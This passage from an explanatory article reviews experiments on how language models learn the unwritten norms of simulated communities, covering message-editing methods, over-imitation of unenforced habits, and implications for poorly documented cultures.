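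Wynn and colleagues then added a separate component that edits each message before the newcomer sends it. They tried four designs.

- **Direct Edit** rewrites the message to resemble the community's messages without ever stating a rule.
- **Infer + Edit** first writes the norm in one or two sentences, then edits the message to follow it.
- **Theory of Mind** keeps a guess about the norm, a list of what is still unclear, and an estimate of what each of the other two believes the norm to be.
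- **Contrastive** compares messages that followed the norm with messages that met with silence, and looks for the difference.

All four methods helped, but unevenly. Models using Direct Edit, the strongest method, followed the norm about 61 percent of the time on average. Infer + Edit reached 63 percent with Gemma 4 31B but only 6 percent with Qwen3 8B. Results also varied oddly between norms. With Direct Edit, Qwen followed the norm of beginning its messages with the invented word "gramblix" 62 percent of the time, but when the word was "zorbax", it did so only 1.6 percent of the time.

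Some of these failures don't concern norms. Newcomers included a required check mark 79 percent of the time but used the word "true" exactly twice only 6 percent of the time. Counting words while writing is hard for a language model even when it has learned the rule.

Li and colleagues separated the two problems. Their newcomer moves around a simulated place, such as a café or a shop, where other characters follow one of 50 arbitrary norms, for example about which door to use or how to queue. Anyone who breaks the norm gets a red X. After 200 steps of learning, the newcomer has to complete new tasks without breaking the norm. Claude Opus 5 succeeded 55.3 percent of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 44.0 percent, while the smaller open models almost never did. When the researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol the norm, its success rate rose to 90.7 percent, so most of its difficulty was in discovering the norm.

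### Copying habits along with the norm

In real communities, people also do things that nobody requires. Wynn and colleagues gave individual community members habits, such as adding a star or using the word "side", that had no effect on whether anyone replied. Newcomers copied these habits too, and those that followed the norm best also tended to copy the most. In one run, the norm was to include a lightning bolt, but the newcomer's written rule also required a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish".

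Psychologists call this kind of copying over-imitation. Young children do it too, often because they assume an adult's pointless action is a social rule. But Wynn and colleagues cite research in which preschoolers copied fewer unnecessary actions when copying had a downside.

Copying everything was also a reasonable strategy for the newcomer at first. A message with a lightning bolt, a star and two odd words gets a reply just as a message with only the lightning bolt does, and leaving something out risks getting no reply. To give copying a drawback, the researchers limited messages to 200 words and gave the other models long-winded habits, such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet, which would use up about half the limit. They told both the newcomer and its editing component about the limit.

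Both accuracy and norm-following fell steeply in nearly every version, whereas a selective learner would have dropped the sonnet and kept the norm. With Gemma 4 31B, the strongest model for the editing component, both fell by more than half. Wynn and colleagues conclude that the models kept copying indiscriminately. This is plausible, since the versions that had copied most before also had the largest falls. But the long habits also made the norm harder to spot in the transcripts, which may explain some of the fall.

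Stronger models may be more selective. Li and colleagues retested GPT-5.6 Sol on the eight norms it had followed perfectly, this time giving all the other characters an extra habit that nobody enforced. The model still followed six of the eight perfectly and never mistook the habit for the norm. This was an easier test, because the model had already mastered these norms and the red X showed exactly who had done something wrong and when. Over-imitation therefore seems to depend on both the model and the clarity of the feedback, and is probably not a fixed limit of language models.

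### How both results can hold

| | Liu and colleagues | Wynn and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Norms | Documented norms from five countries | 48 invented norms |
| Reaction to a violation | A cool reply and a reputation score | "No response." |
| What the basic memory holds | Norms the learner wrote after each session | Transcripts of the last ten debates |
| Repetition | The same scenarios three times | New questions, same norm |

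The first row explains much of the difference. If a model was trained on text that describes New Zealanders as valuing directness, a failed negotiation only has to trigger recall of that description, but nothing in its training could lead it to "gramblix".

As the third row shows, keeping raw transcripts failed in the debates, while asking a model to write down the norm or edit messages to fit it helped. Updating memory each session is similar, because the learner has to state a norm after every conversation. Both experiments therefore indicate that a record of past conversations is of little use unless the model also works out what people expected.

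Liu and colleagues also ran a test that suggests recall is not the whole explanation. They reversed 15 norms, for instance turning respect for seniors into respect for children, and hid which culture the local came from. Gemma 4 E4B scored −0.42 without memory and −0.03 with it, a larger gain than on the real norms. But 15 scenarios are few, and a reversed norm is easier to guess than an invented word, because a learner whose politeness keeps lowering its reputation can try being rude.

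### Cultures with little written record

When a model talks with someone from a poorly documented culture, its situation is somewhere between those in these two experiments. It can recall norms from neighbouring or related groups, some of which will be right, but it has to learn the rest from reactions alone, as the newcomer did in the debates. Documented norms made the task easier in New Zealand and Japan. Such a culture lacks that documentation, so learning in conversation would probably work worst where developers need it most.

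A model may also have to offend people to learn their norms. In *NormGym*, the models' beliefs about the norm improved most after their own violations, less after someone else's, and hardly at all after they saw others behave correctly. GPT-5.6 Sol once believed that characters had to stay away from members of other groups. It saw 173 moves that contradicted this belief, but dropped it only after getting a red X itself. Human participants said they relied mainly on watching others, or on both kinds of evidence equally.

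This also limits what a model could learn from recordings of ordinary conversation, which contain few violations. Training has not fixed the problem so far. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on some of the norms and raised its success rate on similar new norms from 0 to 13.7 percent, but the model still learned almost nothing from watching others.

Simulating the locals would not avoid these difficulties, because a simulation, like generated dialogues, cannot supply unknown norms. In the scenarios of Liu and colleagues, both the local and the judge relied on norms that people had already documented. For a culture whose norms are undocumented, a real person would have to play the local. That person could also state the norm when the model breaks it, so the model would not have to guess and the developer could, with the person's consent, keep a written record of the norm.
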